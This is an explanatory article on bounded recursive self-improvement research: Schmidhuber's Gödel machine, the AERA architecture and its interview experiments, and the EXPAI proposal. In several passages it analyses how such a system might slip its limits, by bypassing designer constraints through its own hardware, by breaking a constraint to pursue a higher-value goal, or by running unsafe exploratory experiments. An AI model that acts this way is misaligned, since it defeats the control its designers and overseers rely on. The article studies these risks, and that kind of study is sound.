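# Bounded recursive self-improvement: the AERA and EXPAI research at Reykjavik University and IDSIA

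## Recursive self-improvement and what "bounded" means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system uses what it has already learned to make better and better changes to itself. I. J. Good's hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, depends on this process. Between 2009 and 2017 a group of researchers, most of them in Iceland and Switzerland, tried to design systems that improve themselves in this way while staying inside limits set by people. Their two main designs are AERA, a working architecture described in 2013, and experience-based AI (EXPAI), a wider class of systems proposed in 2016.

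Learning a foreign language is an everyday example. A beginner memorises words one at a time, but some months later she can learn by reading simple books, guessing new words from context, and asking a native speaker to explain a phrase in the language itself, so her earlier learning has changed how she learns. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016), a profile for the Future of Life Institute, also compares self-improving machines with people who learn languages or change their habits, and adds that machines could change themselves far more drastically. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) requires the process to continue over the system's whole lifetime, so a one-off improvement does not count.

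The group pursued this through self-programming, in which a running system adds, replaces and deletes parts of its own executable code. In their editorial *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) specify that designers supply the principles for creating programs, and the system works out the details at runtime from its experience. They distinguish three levels. A level-one system combines a fixed set of basic actions into new programs. A level-two system also creates new basic actions, and a level-three system can change the principles by which it does either. Much of machine learning falls outside this definition, because an algorithm that only adjusts an existing program's parameters does not compose a new program. The researchers warn that a self-programming system can go wrong in more ways than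 a hand-written one, and that without strong guiding principles it will quite possibly perform worse. The reason to try anyway is that programmers cannot write code in advance for changes they do not foresee.

Every such system needs a seed, the group's term for the small amount of code and knowledge that designers supply at the start. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) want the seed to be minimal but general enough to get the system started in any environment or task it is meant for.

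### The group and the HUMANOBS project

The work was centred at CADIA, the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents at Reykjavik University, and IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory near Lugano. Kristinn Thórisson and Eric Nivel worked at CADIA, and Jürgen Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink worked at IDSIA. The 2013 report has thirteen authors, whose affiliations also include the University of Palermo, the Technical University of Madrid, Italy's National Research Council and the University of Iceland. Thórisson was also affiliated with the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines.

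Much of the money came from a European project, HUMANOBS, short for "Humanoids that Learn Socio-Communicative Skills by Observation". According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the partners wanted to build a virtual television host that would learn to interview people by watching humans do it, and could eventually run a ten-minute programme. This stated aim had little to do with runaway intelligence. *HUMANOBS*, a republished copy of EU project data, dates the project from 1 January 2009 to 30 June 2012 and gives its total cost as €3,111,729, including €2,025,000 from the EU. ISTC-CNR's *HUMANOBS*, the Italian partner's project page, gives the same dates to within a day. The Icelandic research fund RANNIS provided further grants. AERA grew out of HUMANOBS, and the technical report on it appeared in December 2013, a year and a half after the European funding ended.

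### The Gödel machine

The group defined its approach in contrast to an earlier design by one of its members, Schmidhuber. *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

Two routines run side by side. The solver works on whatever tasks the machine has, and can be any ordinary learning method. The searcher looks for rewrites of the machine's code, including the solver's code and its own. The searcher begins with a set of axioms, statements it takes as true, about the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the utility function, which is the formula that scores success. In the typical case the score is the total reward the machine can expect from the present step t to the end of its life at step T:

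u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r is the reward at each step, and E stands for the expected value given the current state of the machine and its surroundings. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs, and it may carry out a rewrite only after proving what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u(rewrite now) > u(leave the code as it is and go on searching)

The option of continuing to search, on the right-hand side, includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so a machine that proves the inequality has also proved that waiting is not worth it. From this Schmidhuber derives a global optimality theorem: if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that passes the test is the best choice open to the machine, relative to its axioms and utility function. The proof must also account for the effect of the present rewrite on all later ones. However, the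 machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, whether because the axioms are too weak or because time runs out.

Steunebrink tried to build a Gödel machine. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an October 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, he described Sleight, a platform on which running code can inspect and alter its own internals. On an ordinary desktop computer, code had about 50 million chances per second to do this. He considered that part of the problem solved. He was still working on how to encode the system's rules of operation inside a program that the system runs, and he did not know how well existing theorem provers would cope. No full implementation existed when the 2013 report came out. Steunebrink said he was "hedging [his] bets" by working on AERA and the Gödel machine at once.

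### The case against relying on proof

The 2013 and 2016 papers between them make four complaints about proof as the foundation for self-improvement. They differ a good deal in strength.

The broadest objection is that a proof guarantees a system's behaviour only if its assumptions about the world are true. A proof that a delivery robot will never hit a pedestrian, for example, might assume that the robot's camera works in heavy rain. Steunebrink and colleagues argue that in an environment as complex and partly hidden as the real one, the assumptions will always be idealised, inaccurate and incomplete, so the system's behaviour becomes undefined as soon as it meets something its designers did not foresee. They call such proofs "worthless" for the system's role in its environment.

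Schmidhuber had already answered a version of this objection. Designers can give the machine the axioms of probability theory and a set of possible environments, without saying which one is real, and the machine can then prove things about expected reward. This handles noise and ordinary ignorance, but it does not help if the real environment is outside the set, and the machine cannot prove that it is inside. Still, calling proofs "worthless" goes too far, because engineers can check the assumptions behind a proof about one small component much more easily than those behind a proof about a whole robot in a city.

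The complaint about Löb's theorem is more technical. The theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) sets out in a few lines, concerns formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" for some statement X, it can already prove X. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true", and by the theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1.

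Suppose a machine is about to hand over to a successor that has the same axioms and will act whenever it proves an action safe. The machine cannot predict which proofs the successor will find, so it must prove in advance that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Because the axioms are the same, it would have to prove this about its own proofs too, which Löb's theorem rules out. The machine can prove it for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can prove it only for a still weaker one, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* gives the usual name for this difficulty, the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" refers to agents that keep producing similar or better versions of themselves, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

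Logicians have made progress on the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can use a proof to justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. It also suggests limiting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. This work is all theory about idealised agents, but it makes the obstacle look more like a research problem than a fatal flaw.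 The 2016 paper also mentions the active search for workarounds.

Their complaint about search is more practical. To find rewrites that it can prove beneficial, a machine needs either very powerful axioms, which require "tremendous foresight" from the programmers, or a search that Nivel and colleagues expect to be intractable. In the original proposal, the searcher works through possible proofs systematically until it finds one that justifies a rewrite. That proof must also cover the cumulative effect of all future rewrites. Steunebrink and colleagues add that most researchers had ignored where candidate rewrites come from and asked only whether an agent could approve one it was given.

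Schmidhuber replies that a proof need only show which option is better, not by how much. For instance, doubling the speed of a subroutine may be easy to justify. He also points out that humans run into the same limits when proofs are hard. Theorem provers have become far stronger since these exchanges, which weakens the complaint about search, but someone must still supply the axioms.

The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* describes formal proofs of this kind as nearly impossible to implement, and reports that most current self-improving systems rely on benchmark scores instead. But the team at KAUST, a Saudi university, argues that a high-scoring agent may produce weak descendants, while one that looks less capable may start a more productive line.

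The last complaint is about goals, and better logic cannot answer it. A Gödel machine can change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. In the original paper, Schmidhuber treated this as a safeguard, since it stops the machine from adopting a "bogus" function that promises easy rewards. In 2016, Steunebrink and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, treated the same property as a danger. They argued that human designers are not wise enough to write a flawless utility function, and that a machine that provably preserves a flawed one will pursue the flaw perfectly. They are right, but the problem is not limited to machines that rely on proof. Any system that protects its goals from change will also protect the mistakes in them, so a system that learns from experience also needs some way for people to correct its goals, which EXPAI includes.

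Defenders of proof can reasonably reply to the case as a whole that small risks add up. If each self-modification has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, then over a million independent modifications the chance of at least one such harm is about 63%. Testing a system in the world can seldom reduce the risk of each change enough to keep the total risk low, whereas a proof can if its assumptions hold. The group's answer is to keep each change small and reversible, so that a bad one does little damage before the system drops it, but this works only for mistakes that become apparent in time.

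"Growing Recursive Self-Improvers" (2016) describes its approach as "complementary" to proof-based ones and accepts that parts of an EXPAI system may be suitable for formal verification. It rejects proof as the only foundation, on the grounds that no general system in a complex environment can have all the axioms that describe itself and its surroundings.

### What "bounded" means

In their 2013 design, Nivel and colleagues define an autonomous system as one that purposefully reorganises its own components during normal operation, in pursuit of goals. Nobody outside can control it directly. People can give it instructions, but it must evaluate them in light of what it currently knows, "like a human would". Nivel and colleagues balance this freedom with limits from three sources, and call the result bounded autonomy.

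One source is the mission. People give the system its top-level goals and constraints, called drives, and the system generates subgoals to serve them. For a power grid, one of the proposed uses, a drive might be to keep the supply steady and a constraint might be never to overload a line. The system is meant to treat these top-level goals and constraints flexibly, so that when it is short of resources it can concentrate on the most important and postpone or drop the rest. This makes the mission a softer limit, because how firmly a constraint holds will depend partly on the priority that designers gave it.

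The architecture sets a harder limit by never allowing the system to rewrite certain parts of itself. Steunebrink and colleagues give the example of the component that manages the system's drives. If the system could rewrite that component, it might free itself from the constraints its designers had imposed. This is the design's clearest departure from the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any of its own code and whose utility function is protected only by the requirement for proof. The researchers concede that a system unable to delete a drive might still bypass it in a more sophisticated way, such as by operating on its own hardware, and that careful programming cannot prevent this.

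The remaining limit is scarcity, which nobody has to impose because every physical system has finite processor time, memory and inputs, and incomplete knowledge of the world. The group took its treatment of scarcity from Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, who calls it the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt when both are insufficient. "Insufficient" is stronger than "finite". A pocket calculator has finite resources, but they are enough for every sum it is used for. Wang and Li (2016) explain in *Different Conceptions of Learning* that a system with insufficient knowledge and resources has to respond in real time with finite resources while staying open to problems that nobody anticipated. Its solutions are usually the best it can find at that moment, and more knowledge or time could always improve them.

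Nivel and colleagues promise only a "best effort" from AERA, not optimal behaviour. Everything the system knows is provisional, and it may handle the same situation differently the second time because it has learned something in between. They therefore restrict AERA to missions that do not require strict determinism. This restriction is awkward because the machinery they hope to control includes cars and power grids.

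## AERA: a system that writes and deletes its own models

AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) is the group's attempt at a system that tests changes to itself by using them, whereas a Gödel machine would first have to prove them beneficial. Its two main parts are a memory and an executive. The memory holds what the system knows and can do, and its contents change constantly. The executive, which never changes, runs those contents and contains the procedures for adding to them, rating them and deleting them. The design of Nivel and colleagues has no separate module for learning or planning. Both arise from the same small pieces of executable code, which the group calls models.

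### How a model works

A model links two patterns of events. If the left-hand pattern occurs, the right-hand pattern should follow. For example, the left-hand pattern might be a hand moving to a spot while holding a cube, and the right-hand pattern might be the cube arriving at that spot.

The executive can run this model forward to make a prediction about the cube from the sight of the moving hand. It can also run the model backward to turn the goal of having the cube at that spot into the sub-goal of moving a hand that holds it. That sub-goal may match the right-hand pattern of another model, which produces a further sub-goal, and so on until one of them is a command the hardware can carry out. Prediction and planning use the same code, so a better model improves both.

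Each fact in memory has a likelihood between 0 and 1 and a time interval during which the system treats it as true. Predictions therefore have deadlines, and the system can detect when one has failed.

Designers write the drives at the top of the hierarchy and a few top-level models that connect each drive to something observable. In the group's experiments, one top-level goal was to please the interviewer, which in practice meant getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask another question. The system learns most of the other models itself, and a deployed system could have thousands of models.

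Some models, called preconditions, predict when another model will succeed or fail. The system can learn them because the executive records every prediction a model makes as a new input, so a second model can treat the running of the first as an event to predict. Before it runs a model, the system compares the likeliest precondition that predicts success with the likeliest one that predicts failure. This lets the system restrict a model that is right only in some circumstances without editing it.

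Before it acts, AERA also simulates the effects of its sub-goals. It cancels a goal that would make a more valuable one fail, but goes ahead if the threatened goal is worth less. The designers' constraints are also drives, so under this rule AERA could break a constraint, even after predicting the violation, to pursue a goal with a higher current value.

### Learning from surprise

AERA learns when a prediction fails, or when it achieves a goal that no model predicted it would achieve. The executive starts a small program for every new goal and prediction. The program collects inputs until the deadline and, if the outcome is a surprise, searches them for a cause.

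The program first checks whether another model predicted the outcome, and stops if one did. Otherwise it discards the inputs that existing models already used, sorts the rest by time, and builds a candidate model from each, with the input as the left-hand pattern and the surprising event as the right-hand one. It combines inputs that overlap in time into a single pattern. It then replaces particular values with variables and tries to connect them with simple formulas, such as new position = old position + speed × time. If a value is still unexplained, the program adds an older input as a precondition. After a failed prediction the procedure is similar, but the new model predicts that the old one will fail in such circumstances, and so blocks it.

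The search assumes that whatever comes before an event may have caused it. This is a weak rule, since a cock crows before sunrise without causing it, and Nivel and colleagues say that explaining an event this way is closer to guessing than to proving. AERA can work despite many bad guesses only if it deletes them afterwards.

Nivel and colleagues use buses to illustrate how AERA narrows down its models. Suppose the system wants to get to Reykjavik University and has a model in which any bus goes there, whatever its colour, line number or licence plate. It then observes four yellow buses. Two on line 19, with different plates, go to the university, while one on line 14 and one on line 15 do not.

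After the first success, the system stores that exact bus as a precondition in favour of the model. After the second, where only the plate differs, it adds a more general precondition that covers any yellow bus on line 19. It generalises from the two failures in the same way, forming a precondition against the model that covers any yellow bus on any line. Since this would rule out line 19 too, the system adds another model that blocks the negative precondition for line 19.

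If later buses fit the pattern, the general preconditions outperform those about individual buses, which the system then deletes. It also stops looking at licence plates. When it then reaches the university without having checked a plate, the unexpected success leads it to build a shorter model that uses only colour and line number. This model can replace four models. It still includes colour because all the buses were yellow, so the system could not learn that colour is irrelevant.

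### Rating, phasing out and deleting

The executive gives every model a reliability score:

reliability = e⁺ / (e + 1)

Here e⁺ is the number of correct predictions the model has made, and e is the total number it has made. The extra 1 lowers the score most for models that have made few predictions. A model that is always right scores 0.5 after one prediction, 0.9 after nine and 0.99 after 99.

When a model's reliability drops below a threshold, the executive phases it out. The model keeps making predictions, which the executive checks against events, but ordinary models cannot use them. If its reliability recovers, the model returns to normal use. If its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold, the executive deletes the model and cancels the work that depends on it. The executive can also delete models that have gone unused for a long time.

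Under this formula, a model's score falls slowly if the model has a long record of success. With an illustrative threshold of 0.5, a model that has been right in 9 of 10 predictions drops below the threshold after 8 straight failures, when its score is 9/19. A model that has been right in 900 of 1,000 has the same success rate but drops below the threshold only after 800 straight failures. If a shop changed its opening hours, a system with a long record of correctly predicting the old hours could keep relying on them for years.

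Nivel and colleagues noticed this problem, so their system calculates a temporary score from a fixed number of cases whenever it decides whether to phase a model out or bring it back. They explain the calculation only in a footnote and don't specify whether old results drop out. The remedy works if old results do drop out. For instance, if only the last ten predictions counted, either model would fall below 0.5 after four or five straight failures. Scaling a lifetime record of 900 in 1,000 down to 9 in 10 would not help much, because each new failure would still barely change the success rate.

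### Rationing computing time

A system that generates this many candidates cannot run them all. AERA divides its work into small jobs, each of which applies one program, such as a model, to one input. Processor threads keep taking the job with the highest priority, and the system keeps recalculating priorities as deadlines approach and new evidence comes in. For a job that runs a model, the calculation is:

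urgency = 1 − (time left / (longest time left for any input + U))

expected value = urgency × likelihood

priority = expected value of the input × utility of the model

U is a small constant that keeps the least urgent input from scoring zero. The likelihood of a prediction is the product of the reliabilities of the models in the chain that led to it, so priority drops quickly as chains of reasoning get longer. The utility of a model running forward depends on the most valuable goal it has produced that is still open, and the utility of a model running backward depends on its most valuable prediction. The executive scales utility so that the most useful model scores 1.

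Suppose a chain of three models, each with a reliability of 0.9, has led to a prediction with 2 seconds left. Its likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If the longest time left for any input is 9 seconds and U is 1, its urgency is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 and its expected value is about 0.58. A model with a utility of 0.5 would process it with a priority of about 0.29. A fact known with certainty but with 8 seconds left would have a lower priority, at most 0.2 even with the most useful model, because its expected value is 0.2.

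These priorities let the system drop less important work when time is short and try more speculative ideas when it has time to spare. They also create a safety risk, because the job that would have predicted a broken constraint competes with other jobs for processor time, and a busy system may never run it.

### Why the group thinks small changes need no proof

Nivel and colleagues argue that AERA does not need protection against destructive rewrites because it changes itself only by adding and removing very small parts. They argue that adding a model is safe because a new model will almost always start with a lower reliability than established ones, and so has little influence until supporting evidence builds up. Removing a model is safe, in their view, because experience has already shown that it leads to bad results, and because the same failure produces several candidates to replace it.

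This argument is good for familiar situations, where a new model has to compete with proven ones. It is weaker for new situations, which AERA is meant to handle. If no established model applies, the system could act on an untested one at once. The reliability score also treats all mistakes alike, so a model that has been right 999 times in 1,000 scores 0.998 even if its one mistake made the system drive into a crowd.

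Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that the system's rewrites would be useless in an environment that is deceptive or hostile enough. They propose curiosity, a drive to improve the system's own knowledge, as part of the solution.

### The interview experiments

The group tested AERA with an agent called S1, which had to learn to hold an interview by watching two people do it. The people saw each other as avatars across a virtual table. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, and software transcribed their speech and measured its pitch and pauses. S1 received this data as a live stream and then took over as either interviewer or interviewee.

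*Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2014) adds details to the 2013 report, including how much of S1's performance the researchers checked.

| | Experiment 1 (E1) | Experiment 2 (E2) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Interviewee moves cubes and spheres on request | Interviewee answers questions about recycling six objects |
| Language | A few sentence fragments, spoken only by the interviewer | 100 words, spoken by both people, with no grammar supplied |
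| Observation | About 2.5 minutes, 17 turns | About 20 hours, 8,000 turns |
| Performance checked | About 10 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

For E1, S1 started with a seed that included commands for moving a hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing; models of what these commands do; and categories such as colour and object type. For E2 the designers added models that rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak, and the interviewee for speaking.

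From this, S1 learned in E1 that it could get an object moved by asking the other person to move it, and that "there" goes with a pointing gesture. It also learned to interpret "it" as the object its most valuable current goals were about. In E2 it put together whole sentences in the right order, including comparisons of the energy needed to recycle glass and aluminium, and gave answers that fitted the questions.

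The most interesting result came when the team put a time limit on the interview. S1 had seen the human interviewer interrupt as time was running out. When S1 was the interviewer, the interviewee deliberately took too long over the first questions, which S1 had never seen happen. S1 interrupted early because it predicted that the interview would overrun and its goals would fail. It had apparently learned the purpose of interrupting as well as when people usually do it. But this is a single anecdote, and Nivel and colleagues do not report how often S1 interrupted early in repeated trials.

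The team judged errors by inspecting videos of S1's performance. They also used t-pattern analysis, a statistical method for finding events that recur in the same order and at similar intervals more often than chance would explain. Experienced coders labelled the events, such as asking, replying, pointing and turning the head. In E2, the most frequent pattern was a question followed by a reply, both between two people and between a person and S1, and the timing was similar in both cases. The human pairs produced somewhat more complex patterns. This is good evidence that S1 took turns much as people do, but timing cannot show whether an answer was correct, so the claim of zero errors depends on the videos.

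That claim is less impressive than it looks, because the team let S1 watch until it performed without mistakes. The absence of mistakes just afterwards is therefore partly a result of when the team stopped. The sample was also small, at about 100 turns if the 15 minutes of E2 ran at the pace of the observed sessions. An error-free run of that length is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

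The conditions were favourable too. In E2 a filter limited the speech recogniser's output to the 100 permitted words, and all the human question-and-answer pairs that S1 observed were correct. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge in their 2014 paper that incorrect language would have raised the observation time well above 20 hours. The people in E1 were two of the system's developers. The 2013 report states only that the people in E2 were not trained actors, though a remark about "all scenarios" suggests they were the same pair. S1 then performed with one of the people it had watched. Nivel and colleagues see good reason to think its skills would carry over to other people, but did not test it with strangers.

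Even taken at face value, the experiments show learning more clearly than recursive self-improvement. S1 ended up with better models than it started with, and by design those models help direct later learning. But the team did not measure whether S1 learned faster over time. An error curve over the 20 hours, or a second task that S1 learned faster because of the first, would have been much stronger evidence. Comparing the observation times for E1 and E2 cannot show whether learning sped up, because E2 was far harder.

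S1 also left out the part of AERA most relevant to self-improvement. The executive records how well the system is using its resources. The system, or a second copy of AERA in charge of it, can use these records to adjust how the system operates, for instance by raising the thresholds for keeping models or turning reliable sequences of models into faster machine code. The group had built working self-modelling functions for this, but S1 did not use them for control. Another proposed adjustment is to lower the priority of some drives when the system is overloaded. This is in tension with the rule that AERA must never rewrite the management of its own motivations, because a system that can lower a constraint's priority is less tightly bounded than the rule suggests, even if it cannot delete the constraint.

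Nivel and colleagues list other limits of S1. It learned only from surprises in what it observed, so it had difficulty finding hidden causes. It had no curiosity and could not design experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge. The team had tried having the prototype make exploratory movements, but they had to insert goals by hand to do this, so they did not allow it in S1. The models could contain only linear formulas, and AERA had to approximate anything more complex by applying these repeatedly. The researchers also thought it was too early to say whether the design would scale up.

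### Work on AERA since 2013

AERA is still under development in Reykjavik, now also under the name Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture. Cisco has helped fund it since 2019. The project's home page, AERA, calls it the only system that achieves bounded recursive self-improvement. That claim is hard to accept unless "bounded" means bounded in AERA's particular way, because other groups, including the one at KAUST, have working systems that rewrite themselves.

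New demonstrations have been modest. AERA's *Publications*, the project's list of papers up to 2023, includes only two demonstrations of AERA under "Evaluation & Demonstration", both 2014 papers on learning to communicate. The other papers in that section are about evaluating AI systems in general. The developers say in AERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* that they have "only partially solved" many of the engineering problems of coordinating so many small processes in real time.

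The most substantial recent test of AERA is Sheikhlar's (2024) doctoral thesis from Reykjavik, *Autonomous Causal Generalization*. Sheikhlar extended AERA to learn by analogy, so that it can form hypotheses about a new task from its similarity to earlier ones. This addresses one of the gaps in S1, which could not reason about similarity. He tested the extended system on simulated robots that had to grab objects, using the open-source version, OpenAERA, and compared it with Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS. The thesis committee accepted the work without changes but wished that the examples had been "a bit more complex and diverse".

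Parts of the 2013 design are still unfinished in the current software. The 2013 report gave rules for choosing between conflicting goals, but Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson (2024) state in *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* that AERA does not yet handle several conflicting goals, or competing ways to achieve them. They are adding a method that looks for arguments against each plan, and then for ways to defeat those arguments. Whether or not the original prototype could choose between conflicting goals, the current system lacks an ability it would need to weigh a task against a constraint.

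AERA's open-source code comes with a table of functions that the developers update as they demonstrate each one. By May 2026 they had marked learning from a failed prediction as demonstrated, but not learning from the unexpected achievement of an ordinary goal, which is half of the learning cycle in the 2013 report. They also had not marked resolving conflicts between predictions.

Two of AERA's designers have moved on to another system. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) describes a design for industrial automation that should be able to do "work on command". A factory manager could tell it to stop assembling one product immediately and start on another, with mostly the same tools and a new list of defects to avoid, and it would adapt without retraining. Like AERA, it revises its knowledge when predictions fail.

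Holon takes a different approach to safety, however. It reasons about how its parts combine, using methods from software verification and category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. This is meant to ensure that a combination of safe parts keeps a required property, such as staying out of a forbidden area of the factory floor. AERA's designers had argued that small changes did not need such guarantees, so Holon moves back towards formal methods. The 2022 paper is an extended abstract that refers to a book for a reference implementation and reports no experimental results.

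## Experience-based AI: the 2016 proposal for growing and testing self-improvers

"Growing Recursive Self-Improvers" (2016) generalizes the design of AERA to a class of systems that Steunebrink and colleagues call experience-based AI, or EXPAI. An EXPAI system makes many small changes to itself while it works, and keeps or discards each one based on experience. The paper reports no new experiment and uses AERA as its proof of concept. The researchers expect better members of the class to replace AERA.

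The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, recommended a grant of $196,650 for the work. The money came from a 37-team research programme that Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded with about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). According to the grant page, Future of Life Institute's *Experience-based AI (EXPAI)*, the project would produce a "widely applicable EXPAI growth control methodology", a way for people to steer a self-improving system while it is still learning.

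### The parts of an EXPAI system

In the 2016 paper, a system's requirements are its drives plus its constraints. Drives here are only the goals that people set, whereas AERA's designers also counted constraints as drives. A goal describes a state of the world to bring about, and a constraint describes a state to avoid. A household robot might have the goal of keeping the kitchen clean and the constraint of not breaking anything. Any system with constraints also needs a drive to keep its knowledge of the world up to date, because otherwise it could avoid noticing violations by not looking.

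The paper uses "granule" as a general name for a small unit of knowledge. Like AERA's models, granules run forward and backward. The system learns only by adding and deleting granules, so it adjusts one by replacing it.

A fixed controller combines granules with goals to produce actions. It does not learn, and in the researchers' words it "has no real choices". Every goal has a value, which comes from the requirements, and a confidence, which comes from the granules behind it. When resources are short, the controller ignores goals that score low on either. Like AERA, the system simulates the effects of a sub-goal before committing to it.

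People can revise the requirements while the system runs, because even well-meaning designers will discover some of their mistakes only when the system acts on them. If the robot cleans the kitchen by throwing away a half-eaten dinner, its owner can add a constraint about food. The constraint helps only if it changes what the robot does, which is another reason the system must not be able to edit the routines that generate its sub-goals.

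### How a change gains influence

Every self-modification in EXPAI is supposed to be fine-grained, additive, tentative, reversible and rated over time. Suppose a robot expects to stop at the sink but slides into a cupboard. It looks for an explanation of the failed prediction and adds a granule recording that its wheels slip on shiny floors. The change is fine-grained because it concerns one small pattern, and additive because the robot's other granules are unchanged.

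The new granule starts with very low confidence. The controller lets it make predictions but not set sub-goals, so at first the robot only checks whether its wheels slip on shiny floors. If they do, the granule's confidence rises and the robot can use it in plans, for instance by taking another route when it carries plates. If they don't, the robot eventually deletes the granule. The system may later merge a reliable granule into a more general one or compile it into faster code.

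This trial period is stricter than AERA's rule, under which a new model usually had little influence because it had to compete with established ones. But a granule could pass its trial by predicting well and still fail the first time the system uses it to set sub-goals. A falling barometer predicts rain very well, yet a system whose goal was dry weather could not achieve it by pushing the needle up. *About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) likewise holds that correlations can be enough for prediction but achieving goals requires knowledge of causes.

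### Curiosity

The AERA prototype had no curiosity, and EXPAI adds it. The idea comes from Schmidhuber's earlier work, which Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (2013), adapted for AERA. They treat learning as compression, since someone who knows the rule behind a series of events needs less memory to store it. The system rewards itself for progress in compression:

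reward for curiosity ∝ − d(bits needed to describe what it has observed) / dt

If a robot watching a bouncing ball cuts its description of what it sees from 1,000 bits to 400, it earns a reward for the 600 bits saved, and a larger one if it does so quickly. It earns nothing for watching television static, which no rule compresses, or a ticking clock that it already understands.

The 2013 paper suggests a simpler method for AERA, in which the system looks for models whose confidence is changing fast and tests them by bringing about the left-hand pattern. The household robot, for example, would find a shiny floor to drive on.

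Such a test is already an action based on an unproven granule. This undercuts the 2016 paper's claim that the system will delete unsupported granules "without ever having affected the external behavior of the system", because the robot will have driven across the floor to test even a granule that turns out to be false.

The 2013 paper deals with this danger by separating three activities. In Work, the system pursues people's goals and does not explore. In Play, it explores under supervision, with a person near the kill switch if the robot is delicate. In Dream, it has no access to the outside world and instead processes stored events, compresses what it knows and invents tasks for its next period of play. The 2016 paper relies on a teacher and guardian in the early stages, and otherwise lets curiosity compete with other goals as long as it does not conflict with those that people set. This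 safeguard is weaker because an experiment can be dangerous without conflicting with any goal people thought to specify.

### The eight-step argument

Steunebrink and colleagues argue that a system built this way will improve itself recursively:

1. The world has regularities that the system can exploit, and is not too deceptive or hostile, especially while a teacher protects the system early on.
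2. Granules contain all the system's knowledge and skills and fully determine its behaviour.
3. The system learns by adding, deleting and compressing granules.
4. Curiosity gives the system extra goals, which it pursues unless they conflict with people's goals.
5. From 2 and 3, learning changes the system comprehensively throughout its life.
6. From 1 and 4, the system continually gathers good experience.
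7. From 5 and 6, the system improves itself.
8. Because it runs continuously and always applies its best current know-how, it improves itself recursively.

Step 1 is the only stated assumption, and steps 2 to 4 describe how designers build the system. In *About Understanding and Values*, his slides for a 2016 colloquium series, Steunebrink calls the argument a "proof", but adds that how well the system eventually behaves depends on its requirements and experience.

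The argument first breaks down at step 7, so it is not a proof. A system can change all the time, have plenty of good experience, and still not get better overall. For example, the robot might spend a month mastering shiny floors and delete what it knew about stairs to free memory. Compression is supposed to prevent such forgetting, but the argument does not prove that it always will. It also includes no measure for judging whether the robot's improvement on floors makes up for its decline on stairs.

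Step 8 requires the system to keep improving and to get better at improving because of what it learned earlier. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this definition to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. EXPAI might meet it to a degree, because a robot that understands friction should need fewer trials to learn about ice. But its procedures for adding, rating and deleting granules do not change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) requires a system to revise how it learns or gathers experience, and then reuse the revision. By that standard EXPAI is borderline, because its knowledge affects which experiments it chooses but its rule for choosing them stays the same.

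An experiment could settle whether earlier learning helps. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets out the comparison it would need:

J(P(L₀; A)) > J(P(L₀))

L₀ is a learner at its starting point, P is a learning procedure with a fixed budget, A is something kept from earlier learning, and J is the final score. Testing this in EXPAI would mean giving the same new task to two copies of a system, one with its old granules and one with only its seed. The interview experiments with AERA did not include such a test.

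The argument also gives no rate of improvement. A system that gained 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, halving each time, would improve forever but never gain more than about 2% in total. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, observe that self-improving systems tend to improve for a while and then plateau, at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well it measures improvement. EXPAI has no fixed benchmark to exhaust, because new situations keep providing predictions to check. That could delay a plateau, but a system that has learned to predict its surroundings well would have little left to learn from them.

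### When safe changes add up to harm

EXPAI rates granules one at a time, but its behaviour depends on how they combine. One granule might encode that closing the windows keeps a room warm, and another that lighting a gas heater warms it quickly. Both could have perfect records, yet acting on them together could fill the room with carbon monoxide. A system with 1,000 granules has 499,500 possible pairs, far more than it could try out. Simulating the plan would reveal the danger only if the system already had a granule about carbon monoxide.

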